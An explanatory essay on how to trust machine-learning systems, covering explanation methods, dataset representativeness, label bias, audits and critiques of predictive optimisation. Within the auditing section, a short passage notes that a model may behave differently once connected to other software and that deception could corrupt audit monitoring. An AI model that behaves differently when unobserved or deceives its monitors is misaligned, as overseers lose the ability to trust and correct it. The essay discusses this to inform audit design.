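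Most models cannot run with an input missing. SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, typically replaces the missing input with values from other people in the data and averages the results. This can create people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. The number of sets of inputs doubles with each additional input, reaching about a million for 20 inputs, so for many models the software has to estimate each input's share from a sample of those sets.

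A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. For example, it might tell a loan applicant that they would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Readers can understand it without mathematics, and it may suggest what to do next. But there are usually several such changes, and the numerically smallest may not be the easiest for the applicant to make. The explanation also leaves out the rest of the model, so the applicant cannot tell whether the lender weighed everything else sensibly.

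### What developers offer for language models

These methods work better for a model with twenty inputs and one output than for a large language model (LLM), whose input may be thousands of words and whose output is also text. Developers offer two other kinds of explanation for LLMs.

One form of explanation is written reasoning, a series of steps that the model produces before its answer. A user can check the steps for a wrong figure or a missing case. This is useful even if the steps do not describe how the model reached its answer, just as a reader can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. The steps are much weaker evidence about what caused the answer, because the model may write a plausible argument for a conclusion it reached another way.

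Researchers can also inspect a model's reasons by training a second network to break its internal activity into components, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then change a component and see how the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that components for Texas were active as it produced the answer. When they substituted components for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is better evidence than the model's own account because the researchers intervened on the supposed cause. However, they got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

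### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks it is a mistake to rely on after-the-fact explanations of complex models for high-stakes decisions. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, a person who receives one cannot tell whether theirs is among the other 10%.

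An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while being wrong about how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other inputs correlated with race. Other explanations are too incomplete to help. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps of the parts of a dog photograph that an image classifier used, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

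Complexity also causes practical problems. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, and a defendant who cannot see the calculation will struggle to find it. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to account for this themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it.

The claim that explanations "must be wrong" goes a little too far. Permutation importance can correctly show that accuracy falls by 6 points when income is shuffled, though it isn't meant to reproduce the model. Rudin partly concedes this by proposing to rename most explanations "summaries of predictions". A summary can help a developer find faults, but it is a poor substitute for reasons when a defendant wants to contest a score, especially since, as Selbæk and Hammer note, different methods routinely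 disagree about which inputs drove a prediction.

### Legal rights to an explanation

European law gives people a right to reasons but does not require interpretable models. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

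The EU Court of Justice partly addressed whether a system's reasons must be open to inspection in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

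Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rely on most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. A person significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right applies even when the decision is not fully automated. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

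Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also offers a milder alternative, which would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The milder rule seems easier to defend, because it would produce the evidence needed to decide whether the ban is reasonable.

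### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth", at least for tables of meaningful inputs such as age and income. One of her examples is a three-rule model that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. In data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. This reflects poorly on COMPAS but is weak evidence about machine learning, since by Rudin's account experts designed COMPAS by hand and it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

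Rudin's experience with New York's electricity grid is more relevant. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team made larger gains when it could understand a model's results, find faults in the data and try again. Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect good interpretable models. When data are limited, many different models often predict about equally well. These models form what is known as a Rashomon set, and the larger the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This makes it plausible that a good interpretable model exists, but does not guarantee one for any particular problem.

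Several comparisons support her. In the newer pneumonia study, the additive model with pairs reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven standard ones on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the explainable boosting machine had the highest average AUC on 40 datasets, at 0.9188, against 0.9174 for LightGBM, a widely used form of boosted trees. But the explainable boosting machine's lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. The averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001 on the 24 real ones.

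The choice of interpretable model matters a great deal. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.36 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while a decision tree scored 0.93 and a black box 0.97. There is also no reliable way to choose in advance. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, the kind of task used to flag borrowers.

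The strongest evidence of a cost comes from TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TabArena*. It ranks models by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. These results are from the October 2026 leaderboard in Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), *TabAbax*. The last column gives the average percentage by which the best model on each dataset would reduce the error:

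| Model | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Mitra-v2 | 1,761 | 8.4% |

The gap to LightGBM implies that the explainable boosting machine would perform worse on about 71% of datasets, though usually not by much. Mitra-v2 is a bigger challenge to Rudin's view. It belongs to a group of models, introduced after Rudin wrote, that developers train in advance on many tables so that the models can make predictions for an unfamiliar table without further training. The explainable boosting machine would perform worse than Mitra-v2 on about 95% of datasets, and several models in this group rank even higher than Mitra-v2.

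However, TabArena tests models on data without reworking them. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that reworking the inputs could change the ranking, and Rudin's main claim is that interpretable models help people do this. To settle the matter, researchers could give matched teams the same raw data and time, allow only half the teams to use black boxes, and test the finished models on cases from a later year and another site.

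### Whether trust requires understanding

Some philosophers and computer scientists would deny that trust depends on interpretability, even if interpretability had no drawbacks. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, contrast the demand for transparency with "computational reliabilism", in which people accept that a system is opaque and look for other signs that its outputs are reliable, such as technical robustness and agreement with scientific practice. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors, for example, trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen argues that people instead need to be able to run the system whenever they like, on whatever inputs they choose, and so learn how it behaves.

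Someone with that kind of access could have found the asthma problem without looking inside the neural network, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and noticing that the predicted risk was lower with it. But they would have had to think of testing asthma, as well as chest pain, pregnancy and everything else that might have affected treatment. Shen concedes that interpretability can help when people cannot fully specify in advance what they want from a system, and the pneumonia researchers were in that position.

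## The view that trust starts with the data

The asthma rule was dangerous even though the records behind it were accurate. Some researchers therefore think an audit should begin with the data, since a system is only as sound as the examples it learned from. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) argue that a model is unlikely to work well if its training or test data do not match the setting where people use it. They compare a biased dataset to a faulty capacitor, whose effects can spread through a whole circuit.

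The lender with 330 past borrowers has this problem because all of its records describe people it chose to lend to. It does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so neither its training data nor its test set includes any of them. The model's 80% accuracy may hold only for people the lender would have accepted anyway. Neither more tests on the same 100 borrowers nor a perfect explanation of the model would reveal this.

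### Four meanings of "representative"

Developers often say that their data are representative. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word's history and conclude that it "can rarely stand alone", because people use it for different things. Four meanings matter most in an audit:

| Meaning | What the data must contain | What an auditor can learn |
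|---|---|---|
| Miniature of the population | Each group in its true proportion | Average performance |
| Coverage | Enough people from every relevant group | Performance in each group |
| Random sample | People selected by chance, with known probabilities | How far an estimate is likely to be from the truth |
| Similarity to the place of use | Cases like those the system will meet | Performance in that place |

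Data can be representative in one of these senses and not in another. A random sample of patients at a city hospital may not resemble the patients of a rural clinic. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) cites an investigation of US patient data used to train clinical models. In 71% of the studies, at least some of the patients came from California, Massachusetts or New York, while 34 states contributed no patients.

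The idea of a sample as a miniature of the population is the oldest of these in modern sampling. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, compared a good sample to a small barrel containing the same mixture as a large one. But no sample can match a population in every respect, because each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups, so somebody has to decide which characteristics to match. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard divided people by three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories, which makes 54 groups. Adding ten regions would make 540.

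It can also be impossible to check whether a sample matches its population. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that if nobody knows how a population is distributed, nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents it. This is a serious objection to claims that a sample is a miniature of the population, but a less serious one to random samples. As Chasalow and Levy explain, the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" in 1934 to the sampling method instead of the sample. People can then rely on the method without already knowing the distribution. However, many AI developers use data that somebody else collected for another purpose, so they cannot appeal to the sampling method either.

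Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also read the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in a special track of the 2021 NeurIPS conference. They found appeals to coverage in 61% of the papers and to a miniature in 14%. About 9% asserted that the data were representative without justification.

### Why a faithful miniature can fail a small group

Native Americans made up 0.9% of the Californians in the census data that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used. A sample of 1,000 people with the same proportions as that data would include nine Native Americans. If a system made one mistake about those nine, their measured error rate would be 11%, and with two mistakes it would be 22%. An auditor could not tell from nine people whether the system served the group well.

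A small group can also suffer in training, because a model that minimises its average error has little to gain from getting a few people right. To test this, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained simple models to predict the incomes of working Californians from characteristics such as age, education and race. Some models learned from a miniature of about 31,000 people, matched by age, sex and race. Others learned from an equally large coverage sample, in which people with unusual combinations of characteristics had a higher chance of selection. The last two columns compare White and Native American people:

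| Training sample | Average squared error | Gap in predicted incomes | Gap after allowing for actual income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature | 0.7915 | 0.2401 | 0.0017 |
| Coverage | 0.8321 | 0.1637 | 0.0010 |

The coverage sample increased the average error by 5% and narrowed both gaps. The narrower gap in predicted incomes is weak evidence of fairness, since a model that predicted the same income for everyone would have no gap. The last column is more persuasive because it accounts for what people actually earned. When the researchers applied the California models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage sample did better in 41 of the 50. A broad sample seems to have been the safer choice for a population unlike California's.

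An auditor can avoid much of the conflict in a test set by deliberately including more members of a small group than its share of the population, then weighting the results. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population, and the auditor tests 500 of its members and 500 other people. If the system is wrong about 20% of the group and 5% of the others, the raw error rate is 12.5%. The weighted rate for the population is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 5%, or about 5.2%. This gives the auditor a usable figure for the group and a correct one for the whole population, although the population figure is less precise than it would be with 1,000 people selected in proportion. Developers can also use weights in training, as Amsterdam did for its welfare model, but then a gain for one group may reduce accuracy for another.

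### Meng's identity

Weights correct only for recorded characteristics. People may also be missing from a dataset for reasons related to what an auditor wants to measure. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how much this affects an average.

Let G be the quantity of interest, such as whether someone supports a candidate (1) or not (0). Let R be 1 for each person in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the share of the population that the dataset covers. The average of G in the dataset equals the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G gives the error:

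error = [mean(R × G) − f × mean(G)] / f

Since f is also the mean of R, the expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Here these are σ, the standard deviation of G, and √(f(1 − f)), the standard deviation of R. Dividing by f leaves

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between being in the dataset and the quantity measured. The error therefore depends on how selective the data are, how much of the population is missing and how much people vary.

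Suppose half of American voters support Donald Trump, and 1% of all voters, or 2.3 million people, answer a survey. His supporters are slightly more reluctant, so 0.95% of them answer, compared with 1.05% of other voters. The economics blog Marginal Revolution uses this difference of 0.001 to explain Meng's result in *Big Data+Small Bias &lt;&lt; Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020). Trump's share in the survey is then 0.95/(0.95 + 1.05), or 47.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points too low. The identity gives the same answer, since the product of the correlation (about −0.005), √(0.99/0.01) (9.95) and σ (0.5) is −0.025. Meng estimated a correlation of about this size from a real survey of the 2016 election.

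A random sample of n people has an average squared error of about σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives the size of the random sample that would be equally informative:

n = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ² = (0.01/0.99) × 40,000 ≈ 404

So an estimate of the average from the 2.3 million records is about as accurate as one from 404 people drawn at random. It is also more misleading, because the usual formula would give it a margin of error of only 0.06 points. Collecting more records of the same kind would shrink that margin much faster than the actual error.

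The identity requires no assumptions about how people got into the dataset, but it assumes that the recorded values are true. Its main drawback is that nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has R = 1. Meng could estimate it only because the election revealed the true result.

An auditor can apply the identity to accuracy by setting G to 1 whenever the system makes a mistake. If difficult cases are a little less likely to enter the test set, a huge test set will give an error rate that is precise but too low. The lender could get better evidence by lending to a few hundred randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. This would be expensive, but ordinary loan records, however many there are, can't show whether those applicants would repay.

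The identity applies less directly to training. Meng deals with averages and leaves predictions about individuals to a sequel. From a sample with far too many smokers, a model may still correctly learn that smoking raises the risk of a disease, if smoking has the same effect on the people missing from the sample.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known audit of who is missing from a dataset. It examined commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. Existing benchmarks consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, who made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. IJB-A was a US government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse, but only 4.4% of its 500 subjects, or about 22 people, were darker-skinned women.

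Buolamwini and Gebru built a new benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations differed in skin colour. They classified people by skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and include people of many shades. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, or about 270 people.

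"Gender Shades" then tested three companies' gender classification products. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The test set included 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error around 34.7% is about 6 percentage points. With the 22 in IJB-A, it would have been about 20.

The mix of people in a benchmark also affects the overall error rate. A program that misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else would have an overall error rate of about 2.3% on IJB-A and 8% on the new benchmark. A company could honestly advertise 98% accuracy on IJB-A.

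The error rates are out of date because the companies have since updated their products. They also measure how well the products classified people by sex in posed photographs with steady lighting, not how well they identified individuals. Buolamwini and Gebru tested the products from the outside, so they could show that the products failed but not that unbalanced training data caused the failures. The study is therefore stronger evidence that test data should be audited than that training data is to blame.

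Later benchmarks have paid more attention to how the pictures are obtained. Chasalow and Levy warn that pursuing representative data can lead to exploitation and surveillance, especially of the people least able to resist. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in 2025, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony paid the participants, obtained their consent and let them withdraw it later. This is a clear improvement on collecting faces from the web, but the dataset averages only about 24 people per country or area, so an auditor who examines just one of them still faces the problem of small groups.

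### Label bias

A dataset can match the population perfectly and still record the wrong thing. Most prediction systems learn from labels, the recorded answers they are trained to reproduce. Label bias arises when the label is a poor substitute for what matters, particularly if it is worse for some groups than for others.

In *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2022) identify the step from a real-world goal to a particular set of data as one point where trust can break down. One of their examples is research on whether small loans help people in poor countries. All seven trials they discuss measured business profits, but only five measured household consumption, and fewer measured other aspects of well-being such as community health. Someone also had to decide whether a goat in rural Mexico counted as consumption or investment.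 A model trained on profits might predict them very accurately and still recommend loans that leave families no better off.

Crime prediction has the same difficulty, because police records show arrests rather than offences. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but the police catch half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The recorded rates are 10% and 5%. A model that learns from these records will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and its probabilities will look well calibrated, because the test set also records arrests. Adding more arrest records would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

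*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a real program that used the cost of care to identify patients who needed extra help. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers discovered this by comparing the program's scores with separate measures of illness, which an auditor who has only the cost label cannot do.

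People can have reason to object to a system even when its labels are correct. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the standard price for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing higher death rates. Campaigners replied that figures from a period shaped by slavery might not hold in the future, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the figures. An auditor can investigate the first point by checking whether death rates have changed, but the second concerns what insurers should be allowed to do with accurate data.

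### Datasheets and legal duties

To make such problems easier to find, Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The datasheet's questions cover seven subjects: why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how its creators distribute it and who maintains it. For example, Gebru and colleagues ask whether a sample is representative of a larger set and how the dataset's creators checked. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and spread legal and ethical questions throughout because product teams tended to skip them when grouped together.

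A datasheet is a set of claims about data, and Gebru and colleagues say that it does not prove what a dataset contains or that the data measure what they are supposed to. An auditor still needs to inspect the records. LLMs are trained on too much text to read, so researchers are also trying to trace individual outputs back to training examples.

Many datasets have been published with little documentation. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025), first published in 2023, examined 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories. Very few pages had more than half of the recommended information. Past uses appeared on 95% of the pages, but the data collection period appeared on only 19% and unsuitable uses on 2%. Of the 38 datasets about people, only two had information about consent. The study covered only the pages where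 people download the data, so some of the missing details may have been in accompanying papers, which a developer in a hurry may not read.

Health researchers have developed more specific guidance. The STANDING Together recommendations, published in 2024, contain 29 items on documenting and using health datasets. They call for dataset creators to report which groups are missing or poorly represented, and for users to test for differences in performance between groups. A hospital can ask a supplier for this documentation and the test results, although the recommendations are voluntary.

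Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must consider the geographical and social setting in which people will use the system, and examine the data for possible biases. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which should at least make label bias easier to detect. Under strict conditions, the Act allows them to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. Without such data, they often cannot tell how a system performs for different ethnic groups.

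The article does not define "sufficiently" representative or state whether a miniature is better than broad coverage, so a developer could probably defend either of the California samples under it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend that the creators of a dataset name the target population, say which kind of representativeness they sought, describe the sampling method and report how well the result matches that aim. With those details, an auditor can at least challenge the choice.

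## The view that outsiders must examine the system, and the view that no audit suffices

A datasheet is only useful if it is accurate, and the people who write it usually want others to use their dataset. The lender also gains from a good result on its own test, and an applicant cannot tell whether it is being honest. Some researchers therefore give little weight to evidence about an AI system until somebody outside the maker's control has checked it. Others doubt that any check could justify some of the systems that auditors examine.

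*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a recent MIT Press book by the Marquand House Collective that requires an audit to be "rigorous and systematic". A test shows how a system behaved under certain conditions. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* explains that an auditor must also judge whether the evidence is good enough to support the claim.

### Who does the audit

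Auditors differ in their ties to the company and in how much they can see. The usual levels of access below come from Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*:

| Auditor | Usual access | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, separate from the people who build the product | White-box | Can find faults before launch | Shares the company's interests and rarely publishes |
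| Contracted firm or non-profit | Grey-box | Brings an outside view to confidential material | Depends on the company for fees or access |
| Fully independent researcher, journalist or campaign group | Black-box | Chooses its own questions and publishes freely | Usually starts after launch and often cannot see causes |

Diakopoulos thinks the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the team that does it. If the product team checks its own work, he would call that an "evaluation" or "assurance" instead. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders don't find internal audits credible, partly because they seldom see the results.

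A contracted auditor has more distance from the company, but may hope to be hired again. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. For the most demanding audits, it proposes that somebody other than the audited company pay.

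A fully independent auditor does not need the company's permission. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, could publish embarrassing error rates for three companies' products, but not what caused the errors. Regulators can sometimes combine independence with inside access, if the law lets them demand it.

### An internal audit, step by step

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written by a team mostly at Google, gives the most detailed procedure. It divides an internal audit into five stages and applies them to two imaginary products. One is a tool that helps child protection workers decide which reports of abuse to pursue. The other is a photo booth that takes the picture when it detects a smile.

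In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for, who might be affected and what happened when others built something similar. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, and hardly examine the system itself. A mistake by the photo booth would probably disappoint a customer, while one by the child protection tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.

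In the next stage, mapping, the auditors record who is responsible for each part of the product and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing how a product could fail and what would follow. For example, a smile detector may fail for autistic people, or for people from cultures where it is customary to keep a straight face in formal photographs.

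The auditors then collect the documents they need, including datasheets and model cards, which describe a model's purpose and its performance for different groups. If a document is missing, they may have the product team write it. The smile detector's dataset consists mostly of people aged 45 or under, which gives the auditors a reason to test the detector on older faces.

The auditors use the list of possible failures to decide what to test first. They give the smile detector pictures chosen to cause errors, and test the child protection tool on varied family profiles to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low, according to how likely and severe it is.

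In the final stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The photo booth can go ahead once the team retrains the model on more varied faces, turns off the automatic trigger by default, and tells customers how their pictures are stored. The company may cancel the child protection tool.

Both products are imaginary, so the examples illustrate the procedure but provide no evidence that it finds more faults than ordinary testing. Users of the procedure must also decide how close the error rates of different groups must be before a product is acceptable. Raji and colleagues raise this hard question but have no general answer.

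### What makes a system auditable

Suppose the lender refuses a woman a loan in March, retrains its model in April and receives her complaint in June. To check the decision, an auditor would need:

- a log of the data that the system received about her, the score, the threshold in force and anything an employee did afterwards;
- copies of the model and its training data as they were in March;
- a document stating what the lender meant the model to do, and for which applicants;
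- a way to run the March model again, both on the recorded data and with any mistakes corrected.

Without the old model, the auditor can find out only what the new one would have decided. Verma and colleagues report that many developers consider keeping such records optional and time-consuming, especially when they work on several projects at once.

The document needs to make claims specific enough to check. "The model is robust" is too vague, but an auditor could check a claim that accuracy stays above 75% when applicants overstate their income by up to 10%. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* lists 44 things that such an audit should support. The researchers asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 of them, and 81% of the ratings were favourable, but they have not yet tried the list in real audits.

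An LLM is harder to rerun. Its developer can change its behaviour without changing the weights, by altering the standing instructions, filters, memory or tools, so the log has to cover all of these. A chatbot's output is also usually partly random, so an auditor may have to repeat a request many times to learn how often a bad answer appears.

Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to continue after launch and to treat auditing as a statistical problem. Suppose the lender must follow the four-fifths rule, a US guideline from employment law that says each group's success rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, a ratio of 0.75. With 200 applicants in each group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.91, so the auditor can't tell whether the lender is breaking the rule. With 2,000 in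 each, the range shrinks to between 0.71 and just under 0.80.

Frequent checks bring the opposite risk, a false alarm. If the lender complies and each monthly check has a 5% chance of raising one, the chance of at least one in a year is about 46%. An auditor who monitors a system continuously therefore needs stronger evidence at each check.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how hard the auditor looked. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which deals with the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, proposes four levels:

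| Level | Duration | What the auditor can use | What it may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal records, interviews with staff | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
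| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

The level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is. An auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. A typical level 1 conclusion would be that in three weeks of queries the auditor found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A customer could not infer from this that the system is safe, because the finding is based on only three weeks of queries and covers only reliable help.

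Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, because a favourable report on one product can mislead. A public chatbot may have good safeguards while employees use a more capable version without them. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may also behave differently once a customer connects it to other software.

The January 2026 proposal recommended level 1 for all such developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. It described level 3 as very difficult at the time and level 4 as infeasible. The cost figures are very uncertain guesses. Several of the proposal's many authors also work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in companies buying more of them. This is a reason to want evidence that level 2 audits find problems that level 1 audits miss, though it does not make the scheme wrong.

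### The case against predicting individuals' futures

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to predictive optimisation systems as a class, however carefully anyone audits them. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a future event in someone's life, then using the prediction to make a decision about that person. A college does this if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions, but not if it admits everyone above a certain test score or trains a model to imitate its admissions officers. The lender's system also fits the definition, but GLADYS does not, because it estimated whether a patient already had an ulcer.

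One of their seven objections is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a college can offer mentoring to 100 students. Of the 100 with the highest risk of dropping out, 80 will leave without help, and mentoring would keep only 4 of them because most are moving to another city. Of another 100 at medium risk, 40 will leave without help, and mentoring would keep 15 of them. If the college chooses students by predicted risk, a perfectly accurate model would lead it to mentor the first group and keep 11 fewer students, and an audit of the model's accuracy would not detect the problem.

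A decision based on a prediction can also change the predicted outcome. A lender that charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky makes it harder for them to repay, which makes its predictions more likely to come true.

Kleinberg and colleagues defend prediction by arguing that many policy problems need only a forecast, like deciding whether to take an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across a real policy problem of this kind. In their experience, the best response always depends on its effects.

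The asthma rule and label bias have already illustrated two more of the objections, poor proxies and unrepresentative data. Wang and colleagues add a case in which even a large and varied dataset was unrepresentative. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for deciding whom to release before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. The tool's thresholds are badly wrong there, and courts detain too many people.

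The other objections concern the limits of prediction, unequal errors between groups, appeals and gaming. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did. A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys would have favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant. People whose kidneys failed when they were young would have had a better chance, which would have given patients a reason to take less care of their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed.

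Wang and colleagues think that any engineering that removed these flaws would also remove what makes such systems attractive. A lender could run trials to learn how its decisions affect borrowers, but the results would take years. It could give every refused applicant a proper explanation and a human review, but then it would need many of the staff the system was supposed to replace.

Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They chose eight important ones, including COMPAS and systems for hiring and life insurance, and looked for all seven flaws in each. They found at least some evidence in all 56 combinations of system and flaw, but in 34 of them it was partial or circumstantial, sometimes because the company had disclosed so little. That lack of disclosure doesn't count in the company's favour. Still, eight hand-picked systems cannot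 show that every system of this type fails. The results also don't show whether judges and loan officers would do better. A fair comparison would need to look for the same flaws in human decisions, which Wang and colleagues themselves describe as noisy, costly and biased.

Their alternatives include returning to published rules based on categories such as age and income, or holding a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery seems reasonable for college places or research grants when nobody can predict success accurately, though they accept that it may be unsuitable for bail.

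The February 2023 draft called the entire category "presumptively illegitimate". The abstract of the published version, *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), says instead that the category's problems cause it to fail "on its own terms", meaning that it is not as accurate, fair and efficient as its sellers promise. The later claim is easier to defend, and an auditor could check it.

### Fairness as a property of institutions

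A second group of critics doubts that an auditor can tell whether software is fair by examining it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as courts, not of the tools they use.

The main example is a risk score that advises judges. Suppose it recommends releasing 70 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, so that it treats the groups equally by that measure. The judges accept every recommendation for the first group but overrule 10 of the 70 releases in the second. The court then detains 30 people from the first group and 40 from the second, although the score has not changed. A certificate that the software is fair would be correct, but it would not help the 10 additional people in jail.

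Selbst and colleagues also think that developers lose part of the meaning of fairness when they turn it into a formula. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for a legitimate reason does not, even though the outcome is the same. Which mistakes matter most also depends on the setting. If hiring software wrongly lets an applicant through, the employer holds an extra interview, but if a court wrongly labels someone dangerous, that person may go to jail.

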